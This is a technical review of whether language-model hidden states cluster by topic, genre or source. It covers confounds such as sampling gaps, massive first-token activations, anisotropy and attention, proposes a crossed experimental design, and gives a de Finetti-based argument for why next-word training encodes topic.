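Aharoni and Goldberg give examples of sentences that clustered by subject rather than source. A subtitle about keeping a virus in check and the heading "Viruses and virus-like organisms" from EU legislation both went to the medical cluster, and a subtitle about the International Criminal Court went to the law cluster. But the software text "Automatic Red-Eye Removal" also went to the medical cluster, which suggests that a single medical-sounding word can be enough to misplace a short text.

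Other sentences fell into another collection's cluster because of their form. The subtitles cluster included 372 sentences from other collections, and 228 of them (61 per cent) contained personal pronouns or question marks, compared with 40 per cent of sentences in the whole corpus. One was "What is Avonex?", a question from the medical collection about a drug. The software cluster included 597 sentences from other collections, of which 340 contained numbers. Examples include "34% 25% 34%" from the medical collection and a line of legislation that deletes a reference number.

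Aharoni and Goldberg argue that many of the misplacements are sensible, and that domains may be better defined by the data than by source. That is convincing for the virus subtitle but not for the question about Avonex. They picked these examples by hand, whereas the counts cover every misplaced sentence in the two clusters, nearly four-fifths of all the errors. The counts are therefore better evidence, and they concern form. The count for numbers is harder to interpret, because Aharoni and Goldberg don't report how common numbers are in the whole corpus.

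They also suggest that misplaced sentences end up in the subtitles cluster because it is the least topical of the five, as films can be about anything. If so, that cluster groups sentences by conversational style rather than subject. But the misplaced sentences are mostly short and contain few words that could indicate a subject. Form may matter less for the sentences that BERT placed correctly, and even less for whole documents.

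### Web pages with separate labels for topic and format

A better test needs texts whose topic and genre vary independently. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages that come close to meeting this requirement. They instructed a language model to label a sample of the pages by topic and genre separately, so that the topic of a book excerpt about a first date would be social life, not literature. They then trained smaller classifiers on these labels and used them to label the full crawl.

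Wettig and colleagues also turned each page into a vector and ran k-means with 24 clusters, matching the 24 topics and 24 formats. The clusters' normalised mutual information (NMI) was 0.46 with topic and 0.13 with format. With 576 clusters, both values changed by no more than 0.03.

The clusters' match with topic can't be a by-product of format. If the clusters depended only on format, they could carry no more information about a page's topic than its format does, and the NMI between topic and format is only about 0.10. By the same argument, clusters based only on these 24 topics should have an NMI of at most about 0.10 with format. The observed NMI is slightly higher, at 0.13, so format may have a small influence of its own, though finer topics that tend to appear in particular formats could also explain the difference.

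This is the strongest evidence so far that clusters can follow topic, but the vectors came from gte-base, a text encoder, rather than an ordinary language model. Its makers used contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. The related texts are typically pairs such as a question and its answer, or a title and its article. These share a subject but differ in form, so the training itself may lead the encoder to group texts mainly by topic.

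### Style and genre

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, varied topic and style separately on a small scale. They started from two literary works. In *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus journey in many different styles. Félix Fénéon's *Novels in Three Lines* does the opposite, with very short news items on many subjects in one ironic style. GPT-4o rewrote each Queneau text in Fénéon's style and each Fénéon text in one of Queneau's styles. This produced four classes of 73 texts, in both French and English:

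| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | Queneau, rewritten | Queneau, original |
| Many topics | Fénéon, original | Fénéon, rewritten |

Icard and colleagues ran the texts through twelve models and grouped the vectors into four clusters with k-means. With some encoders, the clusters matched the classes fairly well. For mistral-embed, the average of purity and NMI was 0.85 in French and 0.75 in English. Its clusters separated most of the original Queneau texts from the rewritten ones, although both tell the same bus journey story, so topic can't be the only influence. But the rewritten texts differ in more than style, because GPT-4o wrote them and the English prompt limited the rewritten Queneau texts to fewer than 30 words.

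To compare the two influences, Icard and colleagues measured how far the texts in each class lie from the centre of the class. Fénéon's originals, which cover many topics in one style, were more spread out than Queneau's originals in 9 of the 12 models in French and 11 of 12 in English. They concluded that topic has the stronger effect. But they measured the spread on two-dimensional UMAP maps, where distances are unreliable. It is also unclear how to compare variation in topic with variation in style, since there is no common scale for a change from crime to politics and a change from a sonnet to a telegram.

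Most of the exceptions came from XLM-R and DistilBERT, the only two of the twelve models that are plain pretrained models. In XLM-R, the texts with many styles were more spread out in both languages. In DistilBERT they were more spread out in French, but that result means little because this version of DistilBERT was made for English. Among the ten trained encoders, topic had the larger effect in 19 of 20 comparisons. Two plain models are too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if encoder training strengthens the effect of topic. The web-page results may therefore overstate how strongly topic shapes the averages of an ordinary language model.

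Hidden states of ordinary models contain information about genre. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) averaged Mistral-7B's activations over each text and trained simple classifiers to predict the text's genre. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best classifier scored 0.98 on passages generated by a language model in five categories, such as narrative, instructions and code. It scored 0.71 on real web texts in eight categories, including opinion, personal blogs and discussion. Scores generally rose in deeper layers and were higher than those for a copy of the network with random weights.

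The eight categories overlapped so much on a two-dimensional map that they were hard to distinguish. The map used vectors from a different model, so it doesn't show how Mistral's averages are arranged. Still, the contrast fits the earlier point that a probe can succeed even when no clusters are visible.

These classifiers may have relied partly on topic. One of the eight categories is sports reports, which a classifier could recognise from words about matches and players without any information about genre. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, tested how much this shortcut matters. They showed GPT-4o labelled examples of two genres and asked it to sort new texts between them, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o was right 90.4 per cent of the time when the examples were on the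 same topic as the new texts, and 68.8 per cent of the time when they were on other topics.

The basic prompt in this test didn't mention genre, so GPT-4o could reasonably have assumed that the classes differed by topic. But telling it to sort by genre only raised its accuracy to 70.0 per cent, and detailed instructions to use style and ignore topic raised it to 76.0. The experiment tested the model's answers, not its hidden states, but a probe can also rely on topic to predict genre. A fair test of a genre probe would therefore use topics absent from its training data, and a fair test of a topic probe would use new genres.

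### Traces of the source

A classifier can identify a text's source even when topic and genre hardly differ between sources. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are large collections of training text, filtered in similar ways from the same public archive of web pages, and they have similar mixtures of subjects. Yet Mansour and Heckel's classifier identified the right collection for 74.8 per cent of texts, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached 87.4 per cent, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63 per cent on the same task.

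To find out what the classifier was using, Mansour and Heckel retrained it on altered texts. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting lowered its accuracy from 87.4 to 72.4 per cent. A simpler classifier that used only word counts reached 63.5 per cent, so vocabulary alone gives a little information. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all the texts. Accuracy was 83.2 per cent when it was told to keep the structure and 66.0 per cent when it was told to avoid unnecessary formatting. Layout therefore seems to matter more than exact wording.

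These results don't show that averaged hidden states would cluster by source, since the classifier learned from labelled examples, but they do show how that could happen. In another collection, DCLM-Baseline, the software that extracted the text often put a blank line between sentences. Averaging preserves features like this, which recur throughout a text, so two articles on the same subject could have different averages because different software extracted them.

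He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, used a text encoder and t-SNE to map the problems in six mathematics datasets. Five of the datasets draw on common sources, and their maps looked very similar. The map of the sixth, DeepMath-103K, which comes mostly from discussions on the website Math StackExchange, looked clearly different. Broad subject can't explain the difference, because all the problems are mathematical. Source may explain it, but DeepMath-103K was also designed to be harder and probably covers more advanced topics, which could also separate it from the others.

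### Clusters of mathematics problems

The problems in DeepMath-103K have topic labels, so we can also check whether clusters within one broad subject match its subfields. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, clustered these problems to choose the order in which a model trains on them. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They took the average and maximum of 240 SAE features over each problem and over its solution, which gave 960 numbers per problem. They added 26 simple measurements, such as length and the share of digits, and ran k-means with ten clusters.

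The clusters hardly matched the topic labels. Purity was 0.11, NMI was 0.09 and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) was 0.04. The clusters differed in format, solution length and difficulty as well as topic. For example, limits were the most common topic in two clusters, but one had harder problems than the other. A third cluster had the easiest problems on average, the shortest solutions and the most mixed topics.

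One possible explanation is that the topic labels are too fine, since even ten good clusters can't match a much larger number of topics. In an example from He and colleagues, a label has five levels: mathematics, calculus, integral calculus, techniques of integration, and multi-variable techniques. Jing and colleagues describe their clusters with labels from the lowest level, so they probably used those labels for the scores too.

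Suppose there were 100 equally common topics and each cluster contained only ten complete topics. Purity would be just 0.10, because no topic would make up more than a tenth of its cluster. The ARI would be 0.17 and the NMI 0.67. Fine-grained labels could therefore explain all of the low purity and part of the low ARI, but an NMI of 0.09 is so far below 0.67 that it must have another cause. Errors in the automatically assigned labels may contribute, but they would have to be very common to lower the NMI that much.

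The choice of features is a more likely cause. The 26 simple measurements include length and the share of formula code, so the clusters may differ in length and format partly because Jing and colleagues clustered on these properties. The measurements' influence depends on their scale. If all 986 numbers vary equally, the 26 measurements account for under 3 per cent of the total variance. But if lengths are raw counts in the hundreds or thousands, they could dominate the distances that k-means uses.

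The SAE features may also reflect form more than topic. Half of them describe the solution, whose length and style of reasoning can be similar across topics, and the maximum over a text can depend on a single token. In a separate analysis, Jing and colleagues trained a model to predict difficulty, and 19 of its 20 most useful inputs came from the SAE. The clusters could therefore differ in difficulty even without the 26 measurements.

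The last possibility is that k-means split the data along the largest differences, as it always does. Legislation and film subtitles differ far more in subject than two areas of calculus do. When all the texts are about mathematics, differences in difficulty, length and layout can easily be larger than differences in topic, even if the hidden states contain accurate information about all of these.

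The low scores are therefore weak evidence against topic clusters in plain averages, but they show that clusters of a model's internal features needn't follow topic. It would be easy to narrow down the cause by scoring the same clusters against the upper levels of the topic labels, then repeating the clustering without the 26 measurements, and with averaged hidden states in place of SAE features.

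### A crossed design

To separate the effects of subject matter, genre and source, an experiment needs texts on every topic in every genre, with each genre drawn from more than one source. For example, a researcher could collect encyclopedia articles, news reports, forum questions and interviews on law, medicine, chemistry and football. Each genre would come from two websites, and each website would cover all four topics. With 100 texts for every combination of topic and website, the collection would have 3,200 texts of similar length.

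The possible explanations then predict different scores. The values below assume perfect clusters, and as many of them as there are groups (4 for topic, 4 for genre, 8 for website and 16 for topic and genre together):

| What the clusters follow | ARI with topic | ARI with genre | ARI with website | Topic probe on a new genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | 0 | 0 | Succeeds |
| Genre | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | No better than chance, if only genre is present |
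| Website | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | No better than chance, if only website is present |
| Topic and genre together | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Succeeds if topic has a similar effect in every genre |

If each topic had its own genre and its own website, as in the usual collections, the first three rows would be identical and every ARI in them would be 1.

Real averages probably reflect several influences at once, so it would help to measure the size of each one directly. Write $m_{tgi}$ for the averaged hidden state of text $i$ on topic $t$ in genre $g$, and split it into parts:

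$$m_{tgi} = \mu + a_t + b_g + c_{tg} + e_{tgi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all texts, $a_t$ is the average effect of the topic across genres, and $b_g$ is the average effect of the genre across topics. The term $c_{tg}$ covers anything specific to one combination of topic and genre, such as the way people write about football in forums, and $e_{tgi}$ is what remains for the individual text, including the effect of its website. When every combination has the same number of texts, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance. The researcher can then report, for instance, that topic accounts for 10 per cent of the variance and genre for 20 per cent. In the usual collections, each topic appears in only one genre, so the researcher cannot separate $a_t$ from $b_g$.

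This calculation can also reveal topic information that clustering misses. If genre accounts for more of the variance than topic, k-means with four clusters may well group the texts by genre and score close to 0 on topic. Subtracting $b_g$ from each average removes the mean differences between genres, and topic clusters may then appear.

Finding the texts is the hardest part. The labels from Wettig and colleagues define 576 combinations of topic and format, and many should have enough pages because topic and format are nearly independent. Some combinations are naturally rare, such as developer documentation about religion. A language model could fill the gaps by rewriting texts, as GPT-4o did for Icard and colleagues, but then it should rewrite all the texts so that its style doesn't become another difference between the groups. Roussinov and colleagues labelled genre and topic separately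 in one corpus, but its genres largely come from different sources (the reviews, for example, come from Amazon), so genre and source would still be hard to separate.

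## Can the sample, the averaging or the architecture create the clusters?

A crossed design can separate topic from genre and source, but the experiment itself can still create clusters. These clusters can come from the choice of texts, from averaging vectors of very different magnitudes, or from attention, which makes the tokens of a text more alike even in an untrained network.

### Gaps that come from the sample

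Suppose texts vary smoothly from medicine to law, so that their averages lie evenly along a line from 0 (pure medicine) to 1 (pure law). A researcher collects drug leaflets, which lie between 0 and 0.1, articles on medical law, between 0.45 and 0.55, and legislation, between 0.9 and 1. K-means with three clusters recovers the three sources perfectly, with wide gaps between them and a silhouette of 0.92. If the researcher had sampled evenly from the whole line, k-means would have cut it into thirds, with no gaps and a silhouette of 0.59. The model is the same in both cases, so the gaps appear only because the researcher collected no texts from those parts of the line.

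Aharoni and Goldberg's corpus is an extreme sample of this kind, since it contains almost no texts on subjects between those of the Koran and software manuals. Their clusters show that BERT's vectors distinguish the five collections, but not whether there are gaps between subjects in text in general. One can test that by adding texts from in between, for instance random pages from a web crawl, and seeing whether they fill the gaps. Even a random crawl isn't neutral, because people write far more about some combinations of subjects than others.

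Cutting several passages from each document creates a different problem. Take ten books, two on each of five subjects, with 100 passages from each book. If an algorithm finds ten clusters that match the ten books exactly, its purity by subject is 1 and its ARI is 0.61. But the scores would be the same if the subject labels were shuffled among the books, because every cluster would still contain one book and therefore one label.

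Shuffling the labels among individual passages doesn't reveal this problem, because it brings the ARI down to 0 and makes 0.61 look impressive. The labels have to be shuffled between whole books, which leaves the ARI at 0.61 every time. The simplest solution is to use one passage per document. If there are too few documents for that, a researcher can at least check whether two books on the same subject lie closer together than two books on different subjects.

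Near-duplicates also form clusters. Suppose forty newspapers print the same agency story with small changes. In Doimo and colleagues' density-peak method, all 16 nearest neighbours of each copy are other copies, so the estimated density there is very high and the story becomes a peak. The copies would probably also form a tight, separate group on a t-SNE or UMAP map. Researchers can remove texts that share long runs of words and repeat the clustering.

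Shared templates are harder to notice. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) reports that questions from 14 high-school subjects in MMLU form distinct clusters across layers. But its sample prompt opens by naming the subject, high school biology. In one of the most active dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the word "biology" in that opening sentence had a higher value (147) than any word in the question, including "Krebs" (138) and "cellular" (137). The clusters may therefore partly reflect the label in the prompt, just as the shared example questions may explain much of Doimo and colleagues' result. Giving some questions the wrong subject name would show whether the clusters depend on the name or the question.

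The last sampling problem arises when several documents share one input sequence. This often happens in training, where developers join short documents to fill the available length. The blog post *the curious case of the bos token* describes training runs that block attention between such documents, as the training of Llama 3.2 also did. Without the block, the hidden states of a chemistry article can contain information from a court ruling placed before it. Averaging the whole sequence gives a result between law and chemistry, although neither document combines the two.

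Averaging each document separately doesn't fully solve this, because only one document in each sequence contains the first position. As the next part explains, the vector at that position can be so large that documents at the start of a sequence form their own cluster. Running each document by itself avoids both problems.

### The very large vector at the first position

In many language models, the first token's hidden state is a far longer vector than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a value of 2,622 in a hidden state of Llama 2 7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. If the 4,096 numbers in an ordinary hidden state are roughly normally distributed with that median magnitude, its length is about 19, so the vector with the extreme value is more than 100 times as long.

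The first vector's length relative to the others varies between models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of the first vector jumps by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers of several models. In GPT-2 Medium, the first vector is only about ten times as long as the others, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025).

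The cause is the first token's position. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) show in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that this turns almost any first token towards a particular direction, which the small network in an early layer then amplifies enormously. They tested every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98 per cent produced the spike in each model. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, studied six models from four families and traced the trigger to a single number in that network's input.

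The large vector stays in the residual stream through the middle of the model, until one or more late layers add a vector that cancels it. In Llama 2 7B, the large vector appears in layer 2 and disappears around layer 31 of 32. Averages from the middle layers are therefore much more exposed to this problem than averages from the last layer.

The large vector contains almost no information about the text. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several tasks and found that the first token's hidden state had nearly the same length and direction across them, even though this model doesn't put a special start token before the text. A plain average still includes this vector.

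This can group texts by length. Suppose the first token always has the same vector, of length 1,000. It adds a vector of length 1,000/100 = 10 to the average of a 100-token text, but only 5 to the average of a 200-token text. The two averages differ by 5 in this direction, whatever the texts are about. In the earlier example, where the topic component had length 1 and the noise had length 5, the averages of two 100-token texts on different topics were only 1.58 apart. K-means with two clusters would therefore separate the short texts from the long ones.

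Clustering by length can look like clustering by topic. If the court rulings in a collection are twice as long as the drug leaflets, clusters based only on length will match the subjects.

The effect is greatest for single sentences, because the same vector adds 100 to the average of 10 tokens and 50 to the average of 20. It could be one reason GPT-2 scored so poorly without PCA in Aharoni and Goldberg's experiment, although they used the last layer, where the large vector has usually shrunk.

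### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to share a few dominant directions instead of spreading evenly over the space. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure it within a text as the share of the total squared length that lies along the strongest direction. If $M$ is the squared length of the first vector and $R$ is the total for all the others, they prove that

$$\text{share} \geq \frac{M}{M + R}$$

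In our example, $M$ is 1,000², or 1,000,000. The other 99 tokens of a 100-token text each have a squared length of 26, so $R$ is 2,574 and the share is at least 99.7 per cent. By this measure the text is almost one-dimensional, even though 99 of its 100 tokens point in very different directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested whether this vector causes the low entropy in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's small network adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Similar interventions removed the drop in Pythia 410M, which is similar to the models that Skean and colleagues measured. The compression in these models seems to come mostly from one token.

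The hidden states of ordinary tokens also point in partly the same direction, though far less so. For a short prompt in GPT-2 small, *the curious case of the bos token* reports cosine similarities above 0.5 between the hidden states at many positions. For two random vectors with the same number of dimensions, the similarity would typically be within 0.04 of zero.

### What each correction removes

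Centring subtracts the overall mean from every text's vector, which leaves the distances between texts unchanged. K-means and any other method that uses only distances therefore return the same clusters before and after centring. Centring does change cosine similarities, sometimes for the worse.

The table shows the effect of several corrections on the example with a first vector of length 1,000. Half the texts have 100 tokens and half have 200, and there are so many topics that centring hardly affects the topic components. The first pair of columns compares a 100-token text with a 200-token text on the same topic, and the second pair compares two 100-token texts on different topics.

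| Correction | Same topic: cosine | Same topic: distance | Different topics: cosine | Different topics: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Centring | −0.71 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| Dropping the first token | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Cutting all texts to 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Cutting to 100 tokens and centring | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.6 |

Without correction, all the cosines are close to 1. With centring alone, two texts on the same topic look like opposites because their lengths differ, and two texts on different topics look similar because their lengths match. Dropping the first token fixes both cosine and distance. Using texts of equal length fixes distance, but cosine also needs centring.

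Dropping the first token isn't always enough, because the large vector can appear elsewhere. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues also found extreme values at the first full stop or line break. A heading with neither would lack this second spike, which could separate headings from ordinary prose. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral 7B the spike is at the first full stop, not the first token, unless the text begins with a special start token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds that in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, some tokens have vectors of ordinary length until layer 22, when they become nearly as long as the first token's. These tokens tend to carry little meaning and can appear anywhere in a text.

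Some models have no such vector. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found no extreme values in OLMo 2 7B, and found that the start token affects them in the Gemma family. Design choices also affect how large the values get. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter models, an extra normalisation step after each block lowered the largest value from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved text prediction.

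It is therefore worth measuring the length of the hidden state at every position before averaging. A researcher can then drop every token whose hidden state has an extreme length, or scale all hidden states to length 1 so that each token counts equally. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* used this scaling in its maps of token positions, so the maps could include the first token without hiding everything else.

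Using texts of equal length corrects some effects that dropping tokens doesn't. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and these position vectors trace a kind of helix, so the mean of the first 100 differs from the mean of the first 200. In LLaMA, the same blog post found that the earliest positions form a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones, so a short text's positions may fall mostly in the tail. The post doesn't establish whether this pattern comes from LLaMA's way of encoding position or from the growing amount of context. All its passages were 1,024 tokens long for GPT-2 and 2,048 for LLaMA.

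Using the last token instead of the average doesn't remove the influence of length either. Ding and colleagues found that last-token vectors became much worse at capturing the similarity of texts as the texts got longer.

Centring also depends on the sample. Suppose 90 per cent of the texts are about law and 10 per cent about chemistry, with no large first vector. The overall mean then consists mostly of the law component, so subtracting it removes nearly everything the law texts share. The cosine similarity between two 100-token law texts falls from 0.8 to 0.07, while two chemistry texts still score 0.87. Taking equal numbers of texts from each subject avoids this imbalance but requires subject labels.

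Some researchers go further and suppress the dominant directions. According to Roh and colleagues, some argue that these directions obscure differences in meaning, while others argue that removing them harms the model's performance. The main risk for topic clustering is that some dominant dimensions also respond to topic, so removing them could weaken the topic signal. It seems safer to start by removing the tokens with extremely long vectors, which contain almost no information about the text.

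### How attention makes tokens alike

Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, so it can make the tokens of a text similar without any training. In the simplest case, every token receives the plain average of all the tokens and adds it to its own vector. If each hidden state starts as $m + r_t$, the text's mean plus a remainder, one layer turns it into $2m + r_t$. After $k$ layers it is

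$$h_t = 2^k m + r_t$$

Suppose a text has 100 tokens with unrelated starting vectors of length 1. Their mean has length 0.1, and the cosine similarity between two tokens is about 0. If each layer doubles the mean and leaves each token's difference from it unchanged, then after five layers the mean has length 2⁵ × 0.1 = 3.2 and the similarity between two tokens is 0.91.

But the text's average is now 32 times the original average and points in the same direction, so the cosine similarity between the averages of two texts is exactly what it was in the embeddings. In this simple case, attention makes the tokens within a text almost identical but does not make the texts cluster any more strongly.

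In an untrained network, the last token's vector starts with information about one word and ends up pointing in almost the same direction as the text's average embedding. If the average embeddings cluster by subject because of shared vocabulary, the last-token vectors will too. Subject clusters could therefore appear at the last token without any training, even when every prompt ends with the same word.

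Real attention weights the tokens unequally and transforms their vectors. Geshkovski and colleagues proved a related result in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (2023) for a simplified model whose attention matrices leave vectors unchanged and whose hidden states always have length 1. In this model, the tokens first gather into several clumps and then, given unlimited layers, merge into a single point.

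### Trained and random networks

In a 2026 comparison, researchers tested how far real models follow this pattern. They ran short texts, including a Wikipedia article, an extract from a French novel and some Python code, through several sizes of GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies the same layer repeatedly. They also tested versions of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT with random weights, matched in overall size to the trained ones. For each text, they scaled the hidden states to length 1 and compared the tokens with one another at every layer.

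By layer 5, most pairs of tokens in the random GPT-2 Large had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with far fewer in the trained version. The random ALBERT collapsed almost completely, its tokens occupying fewer than two dimensions. The trained ALBERT's tokens stayed spread out through the 12 layers used in training and collapsed only when the researchers ran the model for more layers. The trained models typically used about 250 dimensions, by a measure based on the same kind of entropy that Skean and colleagues computed.

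The researchers also used HDBSCAN to look for clusters of tokens. This algorithm groups points in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. In GPT-2 Large, about half the tokens belonged to clusters, whether the weights were trained or random. The trained models had around 50 clusters per text, while the random GPT-2 had fewer and tighter ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that the architecture pulls tokens together and training adjusts the weights to counteract that pull.

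The results on similarity support this well, although they come from a few texts and only two random networks. The cluster counts are harder to interpret. Two tokens were enough to form a cluster, so two occurrences of "the" in the same article might count as a cluster. The researchers did not establish what the tokens in a cluster have in common.

They also studied each text separately, so their clusters are groups of tokens within a text, not groups of texts. We can't tell from fifty token clusters in an article on kidney disease whether the article's average lies near those of other medical articles. Strong similarity between a text's tokens also doesn't mean the model has identified a topic, since tokens were more similar in the random networks than in the trained ones.

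Similarity within each text can still make a map misleading. If the tokens of each text gather around their own point, a map of all the tokens from 20 texts will show 20 separate groups. Colouring the tokens by subject will give each group a single colour, even if texts on the same subject are no closer together than any others. A map with one dot per text avoids this. If instead all texts collapse towards the same point, their averages also become nearly identical and any topic clusters may disappear.

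A researcher can measure how much the architecture contributes to clusters of texts by averaging the same texts' hidden states in a copy of the network with random weights, clustering them in the same way and comparing the scores. Chance is too low a baseline, as Zhang and colleagues' probe of an untrained GPT-2 showed. The random copy needs the same corrections for length and extreme vectors as the trained model. Otherwise, a large first vector that exists only after training could lower the trained model's score and make the random copy look better by comparison.

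## Why would a model trained to predict the next word represent topic?

The subject of a text affects which words are likely to come next, so a model that represents the subject will predict better. This is a reason to expect topic in a language model's hidden states, even though it is trained without topic labels. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues make this argument precise with a theorem about sequences whose order doesn't matter. Their probes recovered much of LDA's topic mixtures from GPT-2.

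### Exchangeable words

A random sequence of words is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Documents generated by LDA have this property, so "judge court appeal" is as likely as "appeal judge court". The words still carry information about each other, since seeing "court" makes it more likely that the document is about law, and therefore that "appeal" will appear.

De Finetti's theorem concerns exchangeable sequences that could continue forever. Any such sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden cause $\theta$ at random and then drawn every word independently from a distribution that depends on $\theta$:

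$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)\, d\theta$$

For documents, $\theta$ could be a topic or a mixture of topics. The theorem guarantees only that some hidden cause exists, which needn't match anything people would call a topic. The theorem can also fail for sequences that can't continue forever. For example, if you draw both cards from a deck of one red and one black card, either order is equally likely, but the second card always differs from the first, which independent draws can't guarantee.

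To get the probability of the next word, divide the probability of $n+1$ words by the probability of the first $n$:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, \frac{p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)}{p(x_{1:n})}\, d\theta$$

The fraction equals $p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})$ by Bayes' rule, which is the probability of each possible cause given the words so far. Researchers often call this distribution a belief, meaning only a set of probabilities. The best possible prediction is therefore the average of the predictions under each hidden cause, weighted by this belief. A model that predicts exchangeable data perfectly must output the same average, however it computes it.

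### A belief updated over three words

Suppose every document is entirely about medicine or entirely about law, both are equally common, and four of the words have these probabilities:

| Word | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| evidence | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| dose | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| court | 0.0005 | 0.010 |

If a document starts with "patient", "evidence" and "dose", each word changes the odds that the document is about medicine rather than law. It multiplies them by the word's probability in medical text divided by its probability in legal text, which is 4 for "patient", 1/2 for "evidence" and 10 for "dose".

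| Words so far | Odds of medicine to law | Probability of medicine | Probability that "court" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.0053 |
| patient | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.0024 |
| patient, evidence | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.0037 |
| patient, evidence, dose | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.0010 |

The last column is the average from the formula. After "patient", for example, the average is 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.0024. A model that ignored the earlier words would keep predicting "court" with probability 0.0053, which is more than five times too high by the end. Training penalises errors like this, which pushes the model to track topic.

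The three words give odds of 20 to 1 in any order. On a logarithmic scale, their contributions add up to 1.4 − 0.7 + 2.3 = 3.0. A transformer could store each word's contribution along one direction of its embedding and use attention to combine them. Attention averages instead of adding, so the network would also have to account for the number of words.

### What the hidden state has to keep

A summary $s$ of the past is predictive sufficient if it predicts the next word as well as the full past does:

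$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n}))$$

In the example, the probability of medicine is such a summary, so a model could discard the individual words and still predict equally well. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) argue in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that the hidden state from which a perfect model computes its prediction must also be a predictive sufficient statistic. What the state should contain depends on the data. For independent draws from an unknown bell curve, it should contain a few statistics, such as the mean and the spread. If the hidden cause can change along the way, it should contain probabilities for the cause's next value. If there is a fixed list of possible causes, it should contain the probability of each one.

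The list of next-word probabilities is itself predictively sufficient, so a hidden state can meet this requirement without always representing the topic. In the two-topic example, the belief about the topic can still be worked out from the predicted probability of "court". But in real text, the word after "in accordance" is almost certainly "with", whatever the document is about, so the last hidden state could drop the topic there without harming the prediction.

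*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a stricter notion, a belief state, which must predict the entire future as well as the full past does. Ordinary training doesn't require this of any single hidden state, because a transformer can attend to earlier tokens at every step. But it indirectly encourages hidden states to carry information that helps predict later text. Later tokens use earlier hidden states through attention, so a hidden state that represents the topic can improve later predictions even when its own next word doesn't depend on the topic. This applies only to layers before the last, because later tokens can't attend to the last layer's output.

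### Transformers trained on data with known causes

Zhang, Li and Griffiths tested their argument on artificial sequences, for which they could calculate the correct summary. They trained three-layer transformers with hidden states of 128 numbers, then fitted probes to the last token's hidden state.

In one experiment, each sequence consisted of 500 numbers drawn from a bell curve with its own mean and spread. The probes recovered both, even for sequences centred around 5 when the training sequences were centred around 1. Recovering the spread is more surprising, because the best single guess for the next number is close to the mean of the earlier ones and doesn't require the spread. This suggests the transformer stored more than its best guess, but it also means the need to predict doesn't fully explain what the probes found. A comparison with an untrained network would have helped, since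 even random attention averages over tokens and could let a probe recover the mean.

A hidden state of 128 numbers could store a short sequence instead of summarising it. To check, the researchers probed the hidden state of the tenth token for each of the first ten numbers in the sequence. The probe recovered the tenth number perfectly but gave only noisy estimates of the other nine, although it recovered the mean and spread of all ten accurately. Noisy estimates are expected even without memorisation, because anything that reveals the mean gives a rough idea of each number. The test can't rule out that the hidden state stores the earlier numbers in a form the probe can't read.

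They next used sequences of symbols whose hidden cause could switch between four values, a little like a document that moves between topics. The probe's most likely next value matched the exact calculation 90.8 per cent of the time. After one more symbol, the probe could recover the updated estimate for that step with 86.5 per cent accuracy, but the outdated estimate with only 66.6 per cent. The transformer therefore seems to replace its old estimate instead of keeping it. However, the 66.6 per cent figure varied widely between training runs.

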